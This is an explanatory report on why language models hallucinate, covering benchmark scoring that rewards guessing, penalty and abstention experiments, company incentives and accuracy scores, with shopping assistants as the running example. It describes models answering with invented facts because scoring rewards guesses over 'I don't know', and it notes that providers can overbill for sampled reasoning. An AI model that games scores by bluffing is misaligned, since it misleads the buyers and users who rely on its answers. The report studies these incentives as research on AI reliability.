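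Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this. In false generalization, it applies what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects food at the same time every day because the farmer has always fed it then, until one day the farmer slaughters it. In an open world, where the future may differ from the past and nobody knows all the tasks in advance, no amount of experience rules out such a mistake. A second model that looks for errors doesn't solve the problem, because it too must generalize to cases it hasn't seen.

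All this seems right to me, but it's about whether forecasts are guaranteed, not how often they come true. A forecast with no guarantee can still come true 999 times in 1,000. The argument also needs a reason why the model can't abstain. Bowen Xu says we don't want a machine that only repeats what it has memorized. If we tell it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x * 2 = x + x, it should work out 1 * 2. That's a fair point about arithmetic, but a model could do the multiplication and still decline to say what a laptop will cost next month.

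### Catalogs and changing prices

Most of these results don't apply to shop catalogs. Catalogs are finite, whereas the breadth results need infinite languages. A model can also look products up, and Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as databases. *Innovation* suggests counting everything a model can retrieve as data it has already seen, so a product weight that an assistant copies from the shop's page isn't new output. An assistant can still add details that the page doesn't mention, such as a matte screen, but none of these proofs implies that it must.

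Prices are harder, because stored prices go out of date. If a shop with 10,000 products changes 2% of its prices every day, a copy from yesterday contains 200 wrong prices, and the lookup program would quote all of them with no sign that they are wrong. Bowen Xu classes such errors as outdated knowledge, not hallucination, in line with the distinction in the first section. The positive theorem of Suzuki and colleagues doesn't help here, because it assumes that the acceptable answers never change. An assistant could instead get the price from the shop's own system when it answers, and no theorem rules this out.

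Other questions can't be looked up in any catalog, such as whether a vacuum cleaner is quiet enough to use while a baby sleeps next door. The assistant has to generalize from noise ratings and reviews, and the open-world argument applies in full, though the assistant can still say how unsure it is.

The table compares the results, using the three meanings of "disappear" from the first section.

| Result | Does it allow "I don't know"? | Does it bound how often errors occur? | Which meaning of "disappear"? |
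|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | Usually counts it as wrong | No | No error on any possible question |
| "Statistically negligible" theorem | Only where it is an acceptable answer | Yes, from above, given enough good data | Negligible rate on the questions people ask |
| Lookup program | Yes | Yes, zero if the database is right | Negligible rate once the model may abstain |
| Breadth trade-off | Yes, but constant abstention isn't breadth | No | No error on any possible question |
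| Innovation bound | Yes, if the training data include it | Yes, from below, for output beyond the data | Negligible rate, with or without abstention |
| Open-world argument | Yes, but not as a general solution | No | No error on any possible question |

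## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

The theorems above don't prevent a finished chatbot from answering "I don't know" when it is unsure, but chatbots often guess instead. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth," Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek wrote "Perfect Guard Group Buy." All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which reward guessing.

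### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing language models) give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know." Suppose a benchmark asks for the weight of an obscure vacuum cleaner, and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.05 points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Guessing still scores higher on average if the chance is 1% or 0.01%, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining. This holds for any kind of model. The OpenAI preprint points out that it applies even to models that search the web, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than "I don't know."

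Guessing can raise a model's accuracy score over a whole test. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses at them, gets one in ten right and scores 64%, but makes 360 false statements. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the guessing model higher. Developers also use such scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so they will tend to keep whatever produces more guessing.

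SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the test, an ideal model would not attempt questions it isn't confident about. But companies often report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. By that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini beats the company's GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini also got 76.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them.

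Even without benchmarks, models could learn to guess from the ratings people give their answers. Developers often use these ratings in post-training, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### Nine of ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. The benchmarks came from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know." Those nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

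The exception was WildBench, in which AI graders score answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer. AI graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which can encourage bluffing.

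Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. One of the four leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection of tests, some of which treat "I don't know" as the right answer. Abstention also matters more on some of the nine than on others. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a long summary without commas, and SWE-bench tests software repairs. A model that fails these tasks produces a bad summary or repair, and it isn't obvious that rewarding attempts at them teaches it to invent a charger's wattage. The review shows that the scoring rule is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's guessing the rule causes.

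### When an answer is worth the risk

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > t = L/(1 + L)

If the penalty L is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. (The OpenAI preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a misprint.) Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), so the threshold is zero.

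Suppose a buyer asks whether a charger fits their phone, and L is 3. This value is reasonable if a right answer saves the buyer ten minutes of reading specifications and a wrong one wastes half an hour on returning the charger. If the model is 80% sure, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 70%, answering loses 0.2 points on average, so it should say it doesn't know or ask what kind of port the phone has. If the wrong charger could damage the phone, L should be much higher.

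A 1-point penalty for wrong answers wouldn't discourage guessing on this question. The charger either fits or it doesn't, so the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, and guessing that answer never loses points on average.

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly will make errors. If its confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 75% and 100% across the answers it gives, one answer in eight will be wrong. Keeping the error rate to at most 1%, however its confidence is spread, would require a 99% threshold. That means a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer, and the model would probably decline to answer much more often.

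Subtracting points for wrong answers is an old rule. India's engineering entrance exam uses it, and the American SAT once did. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the idea that models learn to guess like exam takers isn't new either, but the claim that changing the training and the tests could fix the problem is.

Kalai and colleagues credit the earlier work and propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric." If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is high and a bold one does best when it is zero. If the question states the penalty, a single model could do best in both cases by adjusting how willing it is to guess.

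The preprint also recommends adding penalties to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests. It compares hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening every answer with "Certainly." One extra test could stop that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. But abstaining more often lowers a model's score on nearly every major benchmark, and those benchmarks would easily outweigh one extra test.

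### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through four models to see which scoring rules would favor a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice and then compared its answers. If they agreed, the system returned the first one. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know."

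In the first part of the experiment, the questions didn't mention scoring. The published scores give these results, rounded to whole percentages of all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

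The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raises all four models' average scores. GPT-5's score, for example, rises from 0.05 to 0.28. Penalizing errors was therefore enough to reverse the incentive to reject the check here, even though the questions never mentioned a penalty.

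In the second part, the researchers added the scoring rule to each question. The next table shows average points per question. The figures for penalties of 3 and 9 are for the models without the check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes these figures.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 0, with check | L = 1 | L = 1, with check | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
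| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty, including zero. At zero, where abstaining made no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding both, and the gain of one or two points came from the second attempt. Stating the rule helps because the system can then choose which version of the check to use.

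At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means that at most 75% of the answers it gave were right, although its instructions were to abstain unless it was at least 90% likely to be right.

The experiment's main limit is that nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so it doesn't show how far errors would fall if leaderboards adopted that scoring. The check also can't catch an error that a model makes twice, such as a reseller's typo that other sites have copied. The researchers ran the models on default settings and didn't intend to rank them. It is slightly unclear which OpenAI model they used, because the paper lists GPT-5 and the notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the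 experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2.

### Companies that already penalize errors

Companies care about more than accuracy, which weakens the guessing argument as an explanation for today's errors. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's own rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA.

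Some developers have begun to publish scores that penalize errors. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score," which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy, but they would tell the model about the penalty and would not use the same penalty everywhere. AA-Omniscience, a public benchmark covered later, also penalizes errors.

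Models from these companies still make many errors. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Perhaps the penalties in its training were too small, or the accuracy benchmarks outweighed them. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to want confident answers. Or the model may have been unable to tell which of its answers were wrong, and a change in scoring alone might not fix that. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Until someone does, we can't say what share of a chatbot's errors better scoring would remove.

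### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better incentives may make models guess less often but can't remove the cause. In their view, a language model has no internal record of what it knows. They argue that a high probability for a word means only that the word often follows similar text, and that the model has to write something in any case. Their alternative is a "Licensing Oracle," a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks the answer if the check fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

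Having to write something is a weak explanation for why models guess, since they can write "I don't know." To abstain usefully, a model only needs a signal that tends to be higher when it is right, not deep knowledge of itself.

When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, it evidently declined mostly the questions it was likely to get wrong. About 43% of the answers it gave were right. When the researchers told it never to abstain, it answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, and the change in its scores implies that only about 9% of those extra answers were right.

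*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain, with roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty. But a model with a useful confidence signal can still apply a bad cutoff. According to Moon, GPT-4o in that study abstained on 47% of questions even when its instructions set the threshold at 10%.

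Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that a model can be highly confident in a claim because it has been repeated, not because it is true, as with the reseller's copied mistake. Neither a penalty nor a threshold will stop that kind of error. An outside database could stop it, but only for the products it covers.

### Stating a threshold and getting a model to follow it

Moon tested whether smaller models follow the open-rubric instructions, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. On average they declined 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain," they declined 91%. With that line added, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models'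 behavior depended on the wording of the instruction and hardly at all on the threshold.

Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, then asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These models are much smaller than the ones shoppers use, and the large models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the penalties. Still, this is a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as proof that a model abstains based on how likely its answer is to be right.

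Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models of several sizes can learn to follow stated confidence thresholds while largely keeping their other abilities. It attributes earlier failures partly to an unstable reward scale. At a 99% threshold, for example, the penalty for one wrong answer cancels out the reward for 99 right ones.

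Shoppers rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be before it answers, so in practice the company that runs it would have to choose the threshold. The company could state a reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors in the chatbot's hidden instructions, an approach that *I-CALM* (2026) tested without retraining the model. According to Moon's summary of that study, the reward affected the answers far more than the penalty did.

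A company could also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its own answer was true, adjusting the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and withholding every answer that fell below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 90%, they answered only 4% and got 89% of those right.

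This worked less reliably on unfamiliar questions. When Moon tuned the probability adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, in one case the models scored worse at the 75% threshold than they would have by always abstaining. A shop that tuned its cutoff on questions about laptops would need to test it again before relying on it for chargers.

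## Whether companies have an economic reason to remove errors

A company that runs a chatbot can choose how sure the model must be before it answers. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (*The Conversation*, September 2025), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield gives two reasons to doubt that a consumer company would ever set that threshold high. First, if ChatGPT declined perhaps 30% of questions, people used to always getting an answer would soon give up on it. Second, a model needs several computations to estimate its own confidence but only one to guess, and a free or cheap service may not recover the added expense. Xing makes an exception for business uses in which a mistake costs enough to justify the extra computation.

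### Where the 30% comes from

Xing bases the 30% on the OpenAI preprint, but the number isn't in its main text. The closest figure there is a hypothetical singleton rate of 20% for birthdays, which gives a minimum error rate for one kind of fact in a base model. To convert that into a share of questions ChatGPT would decline, we would need to know how often people ask about things as obscure as a stranger's birthday, and the preprint has no data on that. Abstention rates on SimpleQA can't replace that data, because its questions aren't typical of what people ask chatbots.

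### How people rate a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Xing's first point in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In February 2026 they showed 599 US adults a chatbot's responses to 18 questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. In the other four groups, the chatbot refused to answer either two or four questions, with or without a short reason. After each response, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

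| Response | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| True answer | about 3.8 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 questions | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 questions | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |

Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones, at about 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9, but still preferred a false answer to no answer. This fits the earlier point that user ratings can teach a model to guess. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

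These results support Xing. But at the end, participants also rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it again, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The chatbot that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception and rated it about 0.4 points higher. The overall rating seems to be better evidence for predicting whether users will leave, although nobody in the experiment could switch to a rival, and the highest refusal rate was 22%, not 30%.

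The design put refusals at a disadvantage because the researchers used them to replace equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. Participants were right not to think the refusing chatbots' answers were any more accurate. A well-calibrated assistant would mostly decline questions it was going to get wrong, which would make its other answers more reliable, but the experiment didn't test whether users would notice and value that. Participants also didn't learn that some answers were false until they had given all their ratings, whereas a shopper who receives the wrong laptop might want to lower their rating.

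It is difficult in practice to get a model to refuse only the questions it should. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 made the fewest errors when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions. I expect a model like that would lose users even if it explained its refusals.

In interviews, people who use a chatbot for work were similarly split. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on an assistant for policy and development research that responds "I don't know" when its sources don't cover a question. One user found even that response very useful. Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

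### What a check costs

Xing's second point is easier to quantify. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists its most capable model at $10 per million tokens the model reads and $50 per million it writes. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor, lists the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and the cheap GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. According to OpenAI's price list, a web search costs one cent, plus the cost of reading the results.

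The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- The question, including instructions and earlier conversation, is 1,000 tokens long. Each answer is 500 tokens, including any hidden reasoning.
- Each repeated answer costs the full price, and a simple program compares the answers for free.
- A search returns 8,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page gives this as the fixed charge for two older small models.
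- In the full check, the model writes five answers and searches once. It then reads the question, the five answers and the search results, and writes a final answer.

| Cost per question, in cents | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory | 0.035 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Five answers, compared | 0.175 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| One search, then one answer | 1.1 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Full check | 1.3 | 7.3 | 32.5 |

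The full check costs between 9 and 38 times as much as a single answer, so Xing is right that thorough checking multiplies the bill. For someone who asks 300 questions a month, it would raise the cost from about 10 cents to $4 on Luna, and from $2 to $22 on Sol. Either increase would matter to a company offering the service for free. These figures are based on what OpenAI charges outside developers, and its own costs are presumably lower. Long hidden reasoning would raise every figure in the table.

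A company doesn't have to check everything this thoroughly. Moon's method from the previous section asks the model once whether its own answer is true. On Sol, that means reading about 1,500 tokens and writing one word, which adds 0.3 cents. The consistency check from the SimpleQA experiment needs only two answers, which would cost 1.4 cents on Sol. A company could also save the full check for doubtful cases. If one question in ten needed it, the average cost on Sol would be about 1.4 cents, twice that of a plain guess. (This leaves out the cost of finding the doubtful cases.)

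In a post about the preprint a week before Xing's article, OpenAI made the related point that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. But checks that take little computation can be unreliable, because Moon's method sometimes failed when the type of question changed.

Prices are also falling below the top tier, though Astra launched at double the list price of OpenAI's previous flagship. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026) lists the previous Sol at $4 and $20, a promotional rate, and the previous Luna at $0.20 and $1.20, so the new versions of both cost half as much or less. If prices halved twice more, five answers from Sol would cost less than one did before the cut. But cheaper tokens also lower the cost of guessing, so a rival that skipped the check would still save the same proportion. On Luna, the search fee is three-quarters of the cost of the full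 check, and cheaper tokens don't reduce it.

This assumes that the company pays for the computation. When customers pay for it, extra answers bring in revenue. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies services that sample several lines of reasoning and bill for each one. It finds that a provider can charge for more of them than the task required without any audit reliably detecting it. Business customers may therefore pay for more checking than they need.

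### Between a guess and a refusal

For many shopping questions, the obvious alternative to guessing is to look up the answer, though Xing, in the first point, treats "I don't know" as the main one. An assistant that doesn't know a laptop's current price can search for it, which costs 1.1 cents on Luna, and give the user a price instead of a refusal.

When a search finds nothing, the model can still give part of an answer. The OpenAI preprint mentions other ways to signal uncertainty, including hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions. An assistant might say that a vacuum cleaner weighs between 2.5 and 3 kilograms, or ask whether the buyer means the version with the larger battery. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) acknowledges that constant hedging annoys people and can look like incompetence. It proposes attaching the doubt to a single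 detail, such as one date or one line of code, and leaving the rest unhedged. A buyer's guide could mark one of its twenty specifications as uncertain and still be useful.

Such hints can still work against a company's interests. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model. Less reliance is desirable when the answer is doubtful, but a manager whose target is daily use would see it as a problem.

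### Customers who pay for accuracy

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which firms buy answers from a language model, check them and resell them. Customers can't see how much checking a firm does, but they leave for good after a hallucination. Firms that expect no repeat business don't check answers. If firms expect repeat business, both the amount of checking and the price rise with the share of customers for whom errors are expensive. In one numerical example, firms also switch to a more expensive language model that makes fewer errors once those customers make up about a quarter of the market.

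The price has to include a profit, because otherwise the firm loses no money when a customer leaves. Free chatbots don't meet this condition unless they make a profit from advertising or commissions. The model also depends on customers noticing every hallucination. A lawyer will notice when an invented citation reaches a judge, but someone who casually asks when a film came out may never find out that the year was wrong.

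Competition between the firms that use a model can add to the pressure to remove its errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes one model provider that serves several competing firms. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements. If factual accuracy works the same way, shops that build assistants on a model will care more about its errors than the company that trained it does.

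Model makers compete on errors to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks models on hard factual questions by a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered more than a third. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most right, 68%, but ranks third with a score of 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong. So Google has released a model that, on this test, withholds a full answer more often than the 30% Xing thought would drive users away. The questions are much harder than most that people ask, though, so users may rarely see this happen.

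### When the answer leads to a purchase

A wrong answer about a film usually costs the chatbot's owner nothing, but one about a laptop can lead to a return and a complaint, and a shop that keeps getting laptops back may stop supplying its product data. The shop pays for the return first, though. Legal liability aside, a separate company that runs the assistant loses money only if the buyer or the shop stops dealing with it, or if its income depends on the sale.

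Suppose 100 shoppers each ask whether a certain laptop has a matte screen, and the assistant is 70% sure each time that it does. If it simply says yes, 40 shoppers buy, and 12 of them get a glossy screen and return the laptop. If it admits the doubt and links to the maker's specifications, only 30 buy, some of them a different laptop, but all keep their purchase. With a commission of $20 per sale, the company earns $800 from the confident answer and $600 from the honest one. If a return cancels the commission, the confident answer brings in only $560, less than the honest one. In either case, running the full check on all 100 questions with Sol would cost $7.30, so Xing's second point is weak here.

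Companies that earn commissions therefore have a reason to show shoppers whatever closes the sale, and a reason to be accurate only if a return cancels the commission. If a laptop is 200 grams heavier than promised and the buyer doesn't notice or doesn't bother to return it, the company keeps the commission.

Advertising gives a company even less reason to correct a specification. An advertiser pays when someone sees or clicks an ad, days before the box arrives. A refusal that sends the shopper to Google loses that income, while a clarifying question keeps the conversation going and may even add to it. (Paid influence over which products an assistant recommends is a separate problem, covered later.)

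Sellers can also have a financial reason to leave errors in place. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) points out that a company can profit from a more persuasive sales pitch, while the harm from deceptive product claims usually falls on the public. A shop that trains its own assistant to sell more has this incentive, but unlike an outside chatbot company, it also has to take back the products customers return.

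## How often current models are wrong, from memory and with web search

A chatbot can answer a shopper from memory, using only what its model learned in training, or it can search the web first. Memory is easier to test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, tests it with AA-Omniscience, a large set of short factual questions that models must answer without web access or other tools.

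*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. An AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on law, health, business, software and other fields, each with one short, exact answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Shoppers rarely add such an instruction, so a chatbot may guess more often in everyday use.

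The agent tested the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult, aiming for questions that only an expert could answer. A question about the screen size of a popular laptop would presumably be too easy to include. The scores therefore show how models perform near the limits of their knowledge, and shoppers who ask about well-known products should see fewer errors.

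The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Some of the questions are public, so developers could train their models on the answers. But across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on the public and private questions, so public access doesn't seem to have distorted the scores much.

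### Three measures

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Artificial Analysis then reports:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a published accuracy of about 68% and a hallucination rate of about 70%. Out of 1,000 questions, a model with those rates would get 680 right, answer 224 wrongly (70% of the other 320), and decline or partly answer the remaining 96. It would therefore be wrong on about 22% of all questions, not 70%. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, would be about 46.

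A much weaker model can have a far lower hallucination rate and still be wrong just as often. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%, which again comes to 22% of all questions.

A buyer who already has an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. We can work this out from the same figures by leaving out abstentions and partial answers. About 24% of Fable 5.1's full answers were wrong, compared with 58% of the old Haiku model's, although the two models were wrong on the same share of all questions.

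### A year of scores

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40, seven points above the previous leader. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54, noted in the previous section, was on the harder v1.1, so the improvement since launch is probably larger than these scores suggest.

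The next table shows the published scores converted to shares of all questions. Its last column shows the share of full answers that were wrong.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |
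| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Most of the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to the Fable models came from greater knowledge. The Fable models get nearly twice as many questions right, but they are still wrong on more than a fifth. Google's improvement seems to have come from a lower hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon's is 4%, the lowest of any model.

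Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, but it answers fewer questions. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it must be no higher than about 46. Together, these figures mean that it got fewer than half of the questions right. It was wrong on between 2% and 4% of them and gave no full answer to about half or more. A shopper might find such a model frustrating if it couldn't search the web, but a model that leaves a question unanswered instead of guessing is in a good position to look up the answer.

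OpenAI has also reduced guessing, though from a higher rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate.

Anthropic moved slightly the other way between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On the first version of the test, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The newer model answered an additional 1.8% of the questions correctly and an additional 1.8% incorrectly, so their net scores were level. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 would score worse than Fable 5 if each error carried a 3-point penalty, as in the threshold example from the section on guessing.

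Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not among the leaders on v1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* does rank Fable 5.2 first on the company's broader Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. But AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of that index, which also covers tasks such as programming and office work, so a high rank is weak evidence about a model's factual errors. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues likewise found that several models with high overall scores did poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so much.

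Artificial Analysis runs the test once for each model. Jackson and colleagues repeated it ten times for a few models and found that the overall scores hardly changed. A model's answers can still vary between runs, because it can miss different questions each time and get the same total. In the SimpleQA experiment described earlier, GPT-5's two attempts disagreed often enough that the consistency check withheld more than a third of its answers.

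### How a web search goes wrong

When a model searches the web, the accuracy of its answer depends on several things other than its memory. Suppose a buyer asks whether a kettle's guarantee covers damage from limescale, the mineral crust that hard water leaves.

First, the model has to decide whether to search. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do. For example, a model that is confident about kettle guarantees in general may answer without checking the guarantee for the specific kettle.

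Then it writes a search query, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP," which to software developers means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. A model without this information might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. For the kettle, a query with the brand but not the model number could return the terms for a toaster. Unless the model detects the mistake and searches again, reading carefully won't help, because the right page isn't among the results.

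Next, the model selects a few results to open, which might include the manufacturer's guarantee, a shop's summary of it or a forum post by someone with a different kettle. Models differ in what they choose. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models support long answers with sources, found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often retrieved research papers.

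The reading step can fail because of a file's format. Research papers often come as PDFs, and the models in that test couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they were less able to check details. Manufacturers publish many guarantees as PDFs too. If an assistant can't open the file, it may see only a title and a line such as "2-year guarantee".

When the model writes its answer, it can invent a detail, like the matte screen in the first section. It might write, "The kettle has a two-year guarantee, which covers limescale damage," when the search result mentions the guarantee but not limescale. The buyer can't tell which part is the hallucination.

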